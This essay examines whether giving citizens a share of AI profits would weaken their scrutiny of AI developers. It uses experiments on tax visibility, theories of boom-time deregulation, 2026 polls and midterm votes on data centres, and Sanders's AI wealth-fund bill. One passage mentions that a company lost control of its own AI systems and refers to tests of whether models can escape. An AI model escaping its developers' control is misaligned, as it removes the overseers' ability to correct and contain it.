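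A more convincing finding is that the reminder about taxes increased the sense of ownership only among people who knew they had paid at least two kinds. When interviewers read out five common taxes, including sales tax, and asked which ones people had paid in the past year, 42% of the control group said none. Many of them had presumably paid hidden taxes without knowing it, because anyone who buys petrol or gets a receipt in a shop has probably paid sales tax.

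This helps to reconcile the Blora results with those from Ghana and Uganda. Paler's canvassers took the tax out of a pile of money on the table, so nobody could miss it. A value-added tax is included in the price of goods such as soap, where it is easy to overlook. Tax revenue may make people no more watchful than oil revenue does if they don't notice that they are paying. They may also guard oil revenue as closely as their taxes if they already regard the oil as the nation's property. Whether people feel the money is theirs probably matters more than where it came from, though the evidence for this is stronger on what people say, and on how they behave in games, than on political action that requires some sacrifice.

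### What carries over to AI profits

An American employee can see on her payslip how much income tax she has paid. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed developers' profits instead, that line would disappear. The new revenue would still legally be a tax, but it would be even less visible to her than a sales tax. On this evidence, she might become somewhat less curious about the budget. She would probably still be angry to learn that officials had wasted the money, as the windfall group in Blora was, so auditors and journalists would matter more.

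Politicians and companies could also influence whether a citizen thinks of public money as hers. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil reserves "my oil", and de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that leaders may make such claims to lower what citizens expect. An AI developer could try something similar by presenting its payments to the state as a gift. A government that wanted citizens to see the money as theirs would have to do more than announce that AI belongs to everyone, since a similar statement failed in Uganda. A public wealth fund with named shares might work better, depending on its design.

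The results from Kananga are harder to apply to rich countries. Kananga's residents were meeting the tax collector for the first time, and the state was so weak that nearly nine out of ten could decline to pay, which gave them bargaining power. In rich countries, employers usually deduct income tax before paying wages, so workers can hardly threaten to withhold it. They would lose less leverage than people in Kananga if the tax disappeared.

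All these experiments also introduced a tax or changed how people thought about public money, and none removed a tax that people had paid for decades. A retired teacher who paid income tax for forty years may still think of the treasury as partly hers, while her grandson, who has never had a payslip, may not. If so, any loss of vigilance would come slowly, and an experiment lasting an afternoon could not detect it.

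Finally, the experiments measured how closely people watch those who spend public money, not those who generate it, so they can't show whether people with a dividend to defend would ignore how safely AI companies build their systems. Paler, for example, asked villagers about the district budget, not about safety at the oil wells. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Peru, where 65 people sent the mayor a message after hearing a reminder about taxes or mining fees. Those reminded of taxes asked more often for things that would benefit themselves or their own community rather than the whole district. That fits the worry, but the sample is tiny.

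## Do companies escape scrutiny during booms?

Two American professors have drawn nearly opposite lessons from the history of business regulation. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that companies lose political power when the economy is strong, because people feel they can afford to regulate them. The securities law professor John Coffee argues that financial regulation tightens after a crash and loosens once the public turns its attention elsewhere. Vogel's argument suggests that AI developers would come under more pressure during an AI-driven boom, while Coffee's suggests that they would face less until something went badly wrong.

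### Safety laws in a prosperous decade

Vogel was writing against the idea that business always gets its way. Vogel (1987), in *The new political science of corporate power*, describes a rival school that treats business as one interest group among many, whose power varies with public opinion, the economy and companies' political skill. Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* puts most weight on the economy. A carmaker's warning that a new rule will lead to job losses worries few people when growth seems secure, but frightens voters and legislators when growth looks fragile. In Kirkus Reviews' summary of the thesis, American companies are politically strongest when their economic power is under threat.

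Vogel (1983), in *The Power of Business in America*, takes as his main example the late 1960s, when US unemployment stayed below 4% for four years. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book accusing carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, then had to apologise before a Senate committee, and in 1966 Congress passed laws that led to the first federal safety standards for cars. Consumer and environmental groups replaced trade unions as industry's main opponents. According to Vogel, Congress passed as many consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous 75 years, and companies initiated only a handful of them. Major laws on clean air and workplace safety followed in 1970.

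The timing doesn't fit perfectly. President Nixon signed both of those 1970 laws in December, just after a recession, when unemployment was about 6%. In the 1983 article, Vogel also wrote that the much deeper recession of 1974–75 "probably marked the nadir of business's political influence". It came soon after an oil embargo and Nixon's resignation, and many Americans blamed oil companies for their troubles.

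*Fluctuating Fortunes* is consistent with these dates because its theory concerns confidence in long-run growth, which one recession may not shake. By the late 1970s productivity growth had slowed, and business began to win political fights again. More than a hundred organisations jointly defeated a union-backed bill on picketing, and companies then won a cut in capital gains tax. But long-run confidence is hard to date, and if researchers infer it from how much regulation Congress passes, no evidence could disprove the theory.

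Another explanation comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued that Americans turn against every kind of authority, companies included, about once every sixty years. And companies may have recovered in the late 1970s because the new laws had provoked them into organising. Vogel cites a survey in which many corporate lobbyists gave recent regulation as the main reason their firms had become more political.

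Research on climate opinion supports the idea that hard times make people less willing to regulate. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in 2011 that when a US state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, residents of these states also became less likely to believe that global warming was happening and less supportive of policies to limit it. In California, fewer people named the environment as the most important issue when unemployment rose in their county. Much of the data comes from around the 2008 recession, so it is better evidence that concern falls in a slump than that it rises in a boom. The data also measures opinions and curiosity, and someone who cares about the climate may never put pressure on an oil company.

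### Finance between crashes

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks therefore normally out-lobby investors and the public. After a crash, people are angry enough that an ambitious politician can gain by organising them, and Congress passes a strict law. Their anger then fades while the banks keep lobbying. Regulators write the detailed rules timidly and enforce them weakly, and eventually Congress cuts the law back. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

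Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, but the law was soon weakened. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) reports that regulators never adopted the planned limits on bankers' incentive pay. Congress also raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the original threshold was probably too low, so some of the retreat was sensible.

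He dates the start of the retreat to 2012, when US unemployment was still around 8%. So rules can weaken well before prosperity returns, as long as the public has stopped paying attention. This makes his theory less about abundance than it first appears, because a boom may help the industry's lobbyists but isn't necessary.

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, looks for the same pattern in ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the crises of 2008. In nearly all of them, governments relaxed rules or supervision as the boom grew and tightened them after the crash. Britain's Bubble Act, which banned forming companies with tradable shares without Parliament's approval, stayed in force for a century after the 1720 crash. Parliament repealed it in June 1825, at the height of the next bubble. A few months earlier, some legislators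 had called for stricter enforcement, which provoked MPs who had invested in the new companies.

The United States loosened financial oversight several times before the 2008 crisis. In 1999 Congress repealed the Glass-Steagall Act, which had kept ordinary banking apart from investment banking since 1933. Around the same time, Brooksley Born, head of the agency that regulates futures trading, wanted more oversight of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve opposed her. She left in 1999, and a year later Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from the agency's rules. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory mortgage lending. A federal law that overrode state laws on AI developers without replacing them would resemble that decision.

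Public opinion seems to have moved with the market. In survey data that Dagher presents, Americans' confidence in banks peaked around the time of the Glass-Steagall repeal and again at the height of the housing boom. But voters weren't just inattentive. Politicians in both parties wanted more people to own homes, and from 1993 to 2007 the House held more than 700 votes related to housing and mortgages. Coffee's blunter explanation is that nearly everyone likes easy money. A family that wanted a mortgage had a reason to oppose stricter lending rules even if it followed the debate closely.

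Dagher's survey is seriously limited because he chose booms that ended in disaster. If a government tightened its rules in time and avoided a crash, that boom would not be on the list. The survey therefore shows that loosening often comes before a crash, but can't show how often booms lead to loosening. Staffing figures are also an unreliable guide to how strict supervision was. Ireland's central bank spent more on staff during its boom, but the government was promoting "light-touch" regulation, so the extra staff did little to restrain the banks.

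Sweden is a partial exception. It removed long-standing restrictions on its banks before its crisis in the early 1990s, but supervision did not decay and politicians did not grow close to bankers as they did elsewhere. Dagher suspects that strong institutions and low corruption protected it. Coffee makes a related point about the European Union, where reform after 2008 came more slowly than in the United States but lasted better. Lobbyists there cannot rely on winning over one ruling party, because no party can win control of the whole EU.

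The way voters judge politicians might even encourage the loosening. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, model an election in which voters can't tell competent politicians from incompetent ones. A competent politician can loosen the rules at less risk, so she may loosen them further than she should to show her competence. In this model she takes the risk because voters are judging her, so closer attention to politicians wouldn't necessarily produce better regulation.

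### Why investors check less in good times

Banks and other companies also answer to investors, who have reason to stay alert even when voters don't, because they lose money if they trust the wrong firm. Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, built a model to explain why fraud still flourishes in booms, even if investors are perfectly rational.

Some firms in the model are sound and others are not, and only the managers know which. Each firm publishes a report, which is more likely to look good if the firm is sound. The manager of an unsound firm can falsify the report, at some cost, to improve its chances of looking good. An investor reads it and then refuses the firm money, funds it straight away, or pays to find out the truth first. If she is inclined to fund the firm, she checks it first when

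(1 − q)L > m

Here q is how likely she thinks it is that the firm is sound, L is what she loses by funding an unsound one, and m is the cost of checking. Suppose she would lose 100 on an unsound firm, would gain 100 on a sound one and pays 10 to check. She then checks until she is 90% sure. Suppose also that 80% of sound firms produce good-looking reports, compared with 20% of unsound firms that report honestly and 60% of those that falsify. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following results:

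| Share of firms that are sound | What investors do | What unsound firms do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 69% | Never fund a firm unchecked | Report honestly, since falsifying gains nothing |
| 69–87% | Check some firms with good reports | Some falsify |
| 87–95% | Fund every good report unchecked | All falsify |
| 95–97% | Fund even some bad reports unchecked | Fewer falsify as times improve |
| Above 97% | Fund everyone unchecked | Report honestly, since they get the money anyway |

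So fraud is most common in good times, though not in the very best. Povel and colleagues think this explains why, in the 1990s boom, several big telecoms firms, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, turned out to have published misleading accounts, but few internet firms did. They suggest investors were so keen on internet firms that these firms had no need to lie. But they didn't measure what investors believed, and there may be a simpler explanation, such as that young internet firms had few profits to misstate.

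The model also explains why fraud peaks late. Suppose everyone believes 93% of firms are sound, so investors fund good reports without checking them and every unsound firm falsifies its report. Investors then expect 7 firms in 100 to be lying. If conditions have worsened unnoticed and only 60% of firms are sound, 40 in 100 are lying, and about 24 of those get money without a check, when investors expected about 4. The crash that follows reveals far more fraud than anyone expected, including the people who committed it, even though nobody was careless.

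In the model, making checks cheaper can move fraud into better times instead of ending it. If a check costs 5 instead of 10, the range in which every unsound firm falsifies shifts from 87–95% to about 93–97%. More informative reports can also increase fraud, because investors rely on them more, which makes a false report more valuable. Povel and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules deter fraud only if they make lying harder.

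AI developers publish safety protocols and test results. If customers and officials came to trust these documents after several uneventful years, a developer with an unsafe system would gain more by making its documents look reassuring. Independent audits like those Illinois requires could help if the auditors examined the systems as well as the paperwork.

The same formula gives a reason to keep checking AI developers even in very good times. If the loss from trusting an unsound firm were 10,000 instead of 100, it would be worth checking until one was 99.9% sure the firm was sound. But investors count only their own losses. Someone with $5,000 in an AI company can't lose more than $5,000 on the shares, however much damage its systems do to other people, so investors will check less than the public needs them to.

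### Technology companies after 2017

Criticism of large technology companies grew from about 2017, during one of the longest US economic expansions on record, which seems to support Vogel. US unemployment fell from 4.7% at the start of 2017 to about 3.5% at the end of 2019. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019.

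Prosperity was probably not the main cause. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought thousands of political advertisements. Six months later newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. These scandals might have caused an outcry in a recession too, but they show that a boom need not make people lenient towards companies whose products they use every day.

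Public attention led to less control of companies than it had in the 1960s. Congress questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019, but Congress passed no general privacy law in those years. California passed one in 2018, a month after the European Union's took effect. People also kept using the products. The public can therefore be alert and critical in good times even when the strongest new rules come from outside its national legislature.

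### Visible harm, the source of the boom and voters' assets

Three differences might explain why companies lost out in some booms and escaped in others.

| | Consumer and safety laws around 1970 | Finance before 2008 | Technology companies from 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could people see the harm? | Mostly | Hardly, until the crash | Only after leaks and investigations |
| Was the industry the source of the boom? | In part | Largely | In part |
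| What did voters stand to lose? | Cheaper goods and some jobs | Mortgages and house prices | Free services and some share value |
| What happened? | Strict national laws | Looser rules | Hearings and fines, but few national laws |

Finance differs from the consumer and safety cases in every row, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The technology case is mixed in every row, and its outcome was also mixed. With so few cases, the comparison can suggest what to look for in AI but can't establish a rule.

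Coffee gives good reasons to take visibility seriously. He observes that after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light in 2008, nobody could have campaigned to repeal the rules on mutual funds. But hardly anyone cares about the exact size at which a bank should face stricter supervision. Such a rule is meant to prevent one bank's failure from bringing down others, and when it works, the public has no crisis to notice. The public also disliked bailouts, although rescuing a large bank may be the safest way to stop a panic from spreading, so angry people can still press for the wrong policy.

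AI companies create both kinds of risk. When a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice or a data centre raises a town's electricity bills, there is a victim and a story that people can follow. The risk that a company will lose control of its own systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026, is more like the risk of a banking collapse. During a boom, the public would probably press firmly for action on children's safety or electricity prices, and much less for tests of whether models can escape. Legislators could respond to the public's main concerns and believe they had dealt with AI.

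Carmakers were a large part of the American economy in 1966, but requiring seat belts didn't threaten to end the boom. The boom of the 2000s consisted largely of lending, so a rule that restrained lending also restrained the boom. An AI-driven boom would be more like that of the 2000s. Voters might excuse the developers, as Spanish voters excused mayors whose corruption had helped the local economy. How far they did so would depend on the rule. An audit that cost a developer a few million dollars would leave the boom intact, as seat belts did, while a limit on how capable new models could be might slow it considerably. Developers have an interest in claiming that any rule would slow the boom.

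People have a more personal reason to go easy on an industry when scrutiny could lower the value of their own assets. Politicians have sometimes been in this position too. In 1720 the South Sea Company gave or sold shares to much of Britain's political class, and MPs then let the company set its own terms for taking over government debt. In Spain before 2008, politicians ran many of the savings banks that financed the building boom. Housing is the best example among voters. About two-thirds of American households owned their homes in the 2000s, and for many the house was most of their wealth.

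Owning shares seems to matter less, at least when people own only a few. About half of American families held shares in the late 2010s, often through pension plans that included technology companies, but this didn't stop them from turning against those companies. Many people own a little of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, in the same way, and that probably won't make them lenient either. A household that got a third of its income from AI profits would be more like a homeowner in 2006 who could see that banks were lending recklessly and still hope they would continue until she had sold her house.

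## How the public has responded to the AI boom so far

By late 2026, few American households depended on AI profits the way homeowners in 2006 depended on house prices. Most of the gains had gone to companies and their shareholders. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had revenue of $27 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 and $130 billion two years later. In October 2025 it became the first company with a market value of $5 trillion. Many families own a few shares, but the richest tenth of American households hold nearly 90% of all household-owned shares. Median household income, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in 2024 as in 2019.

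Incomes may have risen since then, but people didn't seem to feel better off. *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) reports that Americans still took a negative view of the economy when Pew surveyed 3,554 adults in July. Some felt worse off because of their power bills. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites Consumer Reports figures in which roughly 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electricity bill had gone up. One in five Americans had cut back on groceries to pay their electricity bill.

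Economists disagree about how many jobs young people have lost to AI, but many young people expect AI to hurt their job prospects. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a panel of election experts held a week after the November midterms. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, had met young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just starting. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, had heard similar fears from his students, including skilled programmers.

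People do get some benefit from using AI, but it falls far short of material abundance. In an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 50% thought AI was good for them personally and 49% thought it was bad. Only 3% called it extremely good for them, while 15% called it extremely bad. Most people have seen an AI-driven boom but shared little in its gains, and the polls and votes of 2026 are evidence of how people behave in that position.

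Most Americans have not been patient about the AI boom, perhaps because they don't expect to benefit from it. Hirschman's tunnel effect would predict that people who see others benefit first wait patiently for their own turn.

### Concern and support for regulation

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has barely moved since. It was 52% again in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, although AI had become far more capable. The question may miss changes in how strongly people feel, because someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is now alarmed gives the same answer both times.

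Opinion on AI policy has shifted more. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% the previous December. Only 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all wanted more. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, reported in The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, also found majorities across party lines saying the government had not done enough.

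In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Answers to poll questions about AI risk depend heavily on wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Three weeks later, the ABC poll asked how high the risk of human extinction was, and 33% called it high. Both results could be accurate, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely, but either figure quoted alone would give a very different impression of public opinion from the other.

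Few people want AI companies to supervise themselves. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 21% chose AI companies, while 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency.

Americans don't have much faith in politicians on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job on it, and in July Pew Research Center found that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies. Having no party to agree with on AI could weaken oversight more than apathy does. In Slovakia, corruption became more important to voters once a new party campaigned against it.

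### How much AI mattered to voters

People can favour regulation for years without it ever affecting how they vote. Polls around the November midterms tried to measure how much AI mattered to voters, and their results seem to contradict each other sharply. Most of the figures below come from Lundry, who compared the main surveys. The last, reported by Mills, comes from Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election.

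| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% said crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centres were | About 25% said crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | 57% said a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced it at all, and only then how much | 33% said they did |
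| TrueDot, whole sample | The most important issue | 3% chose data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |

The TrueDot survey explains much of the disagreement. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves, and the change in wording alone moved the answer by 24 points. When a pollster asks how much something mattered, many people will say it mattered somewhat, out of politeness. OpenAI paid for the survey and might welcome evidence that voters don't care about data centres, but a random split is hard to bias, and Cygnal's figure supports the same conclusion.

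Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used exit polls to argue that data centres were a top issue for most voters, but by that standard almost everything was. When NBC's interviewers asked the same voters about other issues, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said so of the cost of living. Before the election, 84% of registered voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

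Party loyalty is another sign that AI decided few votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Still, AI was rising quickly among the public's priorities. When Navigator asked people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about as many as chose crime or taxes. The rise followed the breakout of OpenAI's models in July, and by September some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The rise also coincided with an election campaign full of advertisements about data centres, so the figures can't show which of these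 developments people were responding to.

Congress may have been slow to notice. According to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff in spring 2026 thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, though the majority were probably right at the time.

### Local votes and a governor's pause

The public has acted mainly against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about them, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. That side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. (Mills cites a count of 41 contests by the election website Ballotpedia, also with one exception.) In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned 546 acres of farmland for a data centre. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% of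 voters chose to overturn the decision, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

These towns aren't a random sample, because a measure often reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organised. But the opposition is broad. In the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters, including 62% of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their community. Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas had voted on the measures.

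Politicians responded before the election. On 3 August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, halted approvals until state agencies had audited the data centres that wanted to connect to the grid (ABC13 Houston, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). He said he was worried about the reliability of the power supply (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*, 2026). About 300 large projects could face delays, but the order left out many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, which Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) describes as the latest in a series of escalating steps ahead of the election. He lost to a Democrat who had also promised to halt new approvals.

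Abbott's pause fits Arnold's argument that politicians act on what voters might punish. Data centres were far from the top issue in the polls, yet Abbott changed course on them twice in two months, even though he governs a state that prides itself on welcoming business.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats take control of Congress. That anger may have helped, but Democrats did well in most places that year, and voters also had an unpopular war and high prices to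 be angry about.

The public response has had fewer results at the national level. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres, but Congress has not passed it. The binding rules on developers in California, New York and Illinois all predate the election.

The backlash looks more like Vogel's difficult case of 1974–75 than the pattern his general theory predicts, since Americans put pressure on the industry even though they were pessimistic about the economy. Pessimism seems to protect an industry only if people think that industry is part of the solution to economic problems.

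### What the industry's money bought

The AI industry tried to influence the election through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, favours more regulation.

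Their biggest fight was over one seat in New York. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost the Democratic primary in June, though he thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

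After that, the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI groups were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. Its side did badly in those races, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

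*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the midterms. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures combine the two industries, and unless AI groups spent very heavily in the last week, most of the money must have come from crypto. The midterms therefore don't prove that AI money can't win elections, but they do suggest that the industry thought its support might hurt a candidate, which is hard to explain if the public wasn't paying attention.

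### Power bills or the AI itself?

Much of this opposition has little to do with AI itself. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use, while 15% named harms from AI. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) also names electricity costs and local control as prominent motives.

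People also oppose data centres more when they would be close to home. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of home.

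People also care about more than their bills. When Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI, the most common choice, at 44%, was safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, weapons and threats to humanity. Mamo found voters upset less by anything specific than by a feeling that the world was slipping out of their control. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centres themselves had.

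People may be fighting data centres partly because they can vote on them. Lundry points out that a town can vote down a building, but nobody can vote down grocery prices. Nor can anyone vote on whether OpenAI tests its models properly. A Wilmington resident who feared that AI would escape human control would have voted the same way as one who feared for her power bill.

Blocking a local data center does little to address fears about AI itself. A company that can't build in Wilmington will look for another town. Abbott's audit covered developers' tax breaks, power and water, so regulators would learn nothing from it about how the models inside behave. A national moratorium, by contrast, could slow AI development.

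Voters also supported bans much more strongly than procedures. The restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres and 79% in votes on a specific project, but only 51% in five votes on process rules, such as requiring a public vote on big developments. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Five measures are too few to support a firm conclusion, and none mentioned data centres, so some voters may have missed the connection. But most oversight of AI developers consists of audits, reports and reviews, and the results are a hint that it is hard to get voters excited about such procedures.

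### Do people who gain from AI want less oversight?

If the comfort view is right, people who benefit from AI should be less critical of it. The best evidence comes from Navigator's polling, in which 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents and 57% of people who said they loved the technology. Enthusiasm may therefore slightly reduce the demand for regulation, but most enthusiasts still want more of it. In the ABC poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them and 57% said it was bad for society, so some people who think they benefit from AI must also think it harms society.

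People can use AI without getting rich from it, however. Young adults have been among the quickest to adopt AI, yet 65% of people under 30 call it bad for society, a larger share than in any older group. A student may use a chatbot every day and still worry that it will take the job she is training for.

Financial security is closer to what the comfort view is about. Among people who were confident about their own finances or the economy, 44% were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 29% were more anxious. Among those who were uneasy, 23% were more hopeful and 49% were more anxious. This fits the comfort view, but party may explain part of the gap, because Americans tend to rate the economy more highly when their own party holds the White House, and Republicans were less anxious about AI than Democrats. Hope also doesn't necessarily make people lenient, since frequent users were much more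 hopeful than other people but wanted almost as much regulation.

Polls about AI rarely require people to accept a trade-off. In the AP-NORC survey, most adults rated both human control of AI and economic growth as highly important, but respondents were not asked to choose between them. Gallup came closer to testing a trade-off in 2025, when 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But slower development is easy to accept for people who expect little from AI. A better experiment would tell half of the respondents that a safety law would delay a $20,000 yearly dividend by two years, and tell the other half about the same law without mentioning a dividend. If support for the law were much lower in the first group, that would be good evidence that people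 are less willing to regulate an industry when they fear losing the income it brings.

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited in 2025. Yet South Korea has had a national AI law in force since January 2026, while the United States still has none. A country whose public likes AI can evidently have binding rules, though the Korean law also promotes the industry and may result more from officials' efforts than from public pressure. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how liking AI affects vigilance.

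None of this refutes the comfort view, which is a prediction about people who have gained a lot. So far, hardly anyone outside the industry and its wealthier shareholders has. Americans in 2026 are alert, but they are also short of money and worried about work. If incomes rose widely, opposition to data centres would probably fade first, since a higher power bill bothers people less as they get richer. Developers could speed that up by paying for their own electricity. The fear of losing control of AI should last longer, but voters don't yet have a way to act on it that is as easy as voting against a local data centre.

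## Would a public share of AI profits sharpen or blunt scrutiny?

In 2026 a left-wing senator, the Trump administration and two leading AI developers all discussed giving the American public a share of AI profits. Some supporters expect people who own part of the industry to watch it more closely. Critics expect voters and the government to start protecting their investment.

### What people would get

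Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in new shares. American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition?*, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to a public fund. Sanders's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. The government could also spend some of that money on health care, education and housing, which would reduce the payments to individuals.

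A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions. The president would nominate its members from names that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. According to Sanders's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill reserves one seat for an AI safety expert and allows no more than four members from any one party. The commission would also put directors on company boards. These directors would have to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare, even at the expense of profits. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January 2027, though Sanders could introduce it again.

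President Trump has talked about much smaller, voluntary stakes. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said in June the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A few weeks later, OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5%, according to *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026). Stakes of this size would bring households little money. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. That is about $175 for each American, and an annual 5% payout on it would be about $9.

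OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and, according to The Decoder, would invest in the broader economy as well as AI companies.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts more weight on taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, through which people would own investments directly. In its own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic considers public wealth funds only for a future of unprecedented unemployment.

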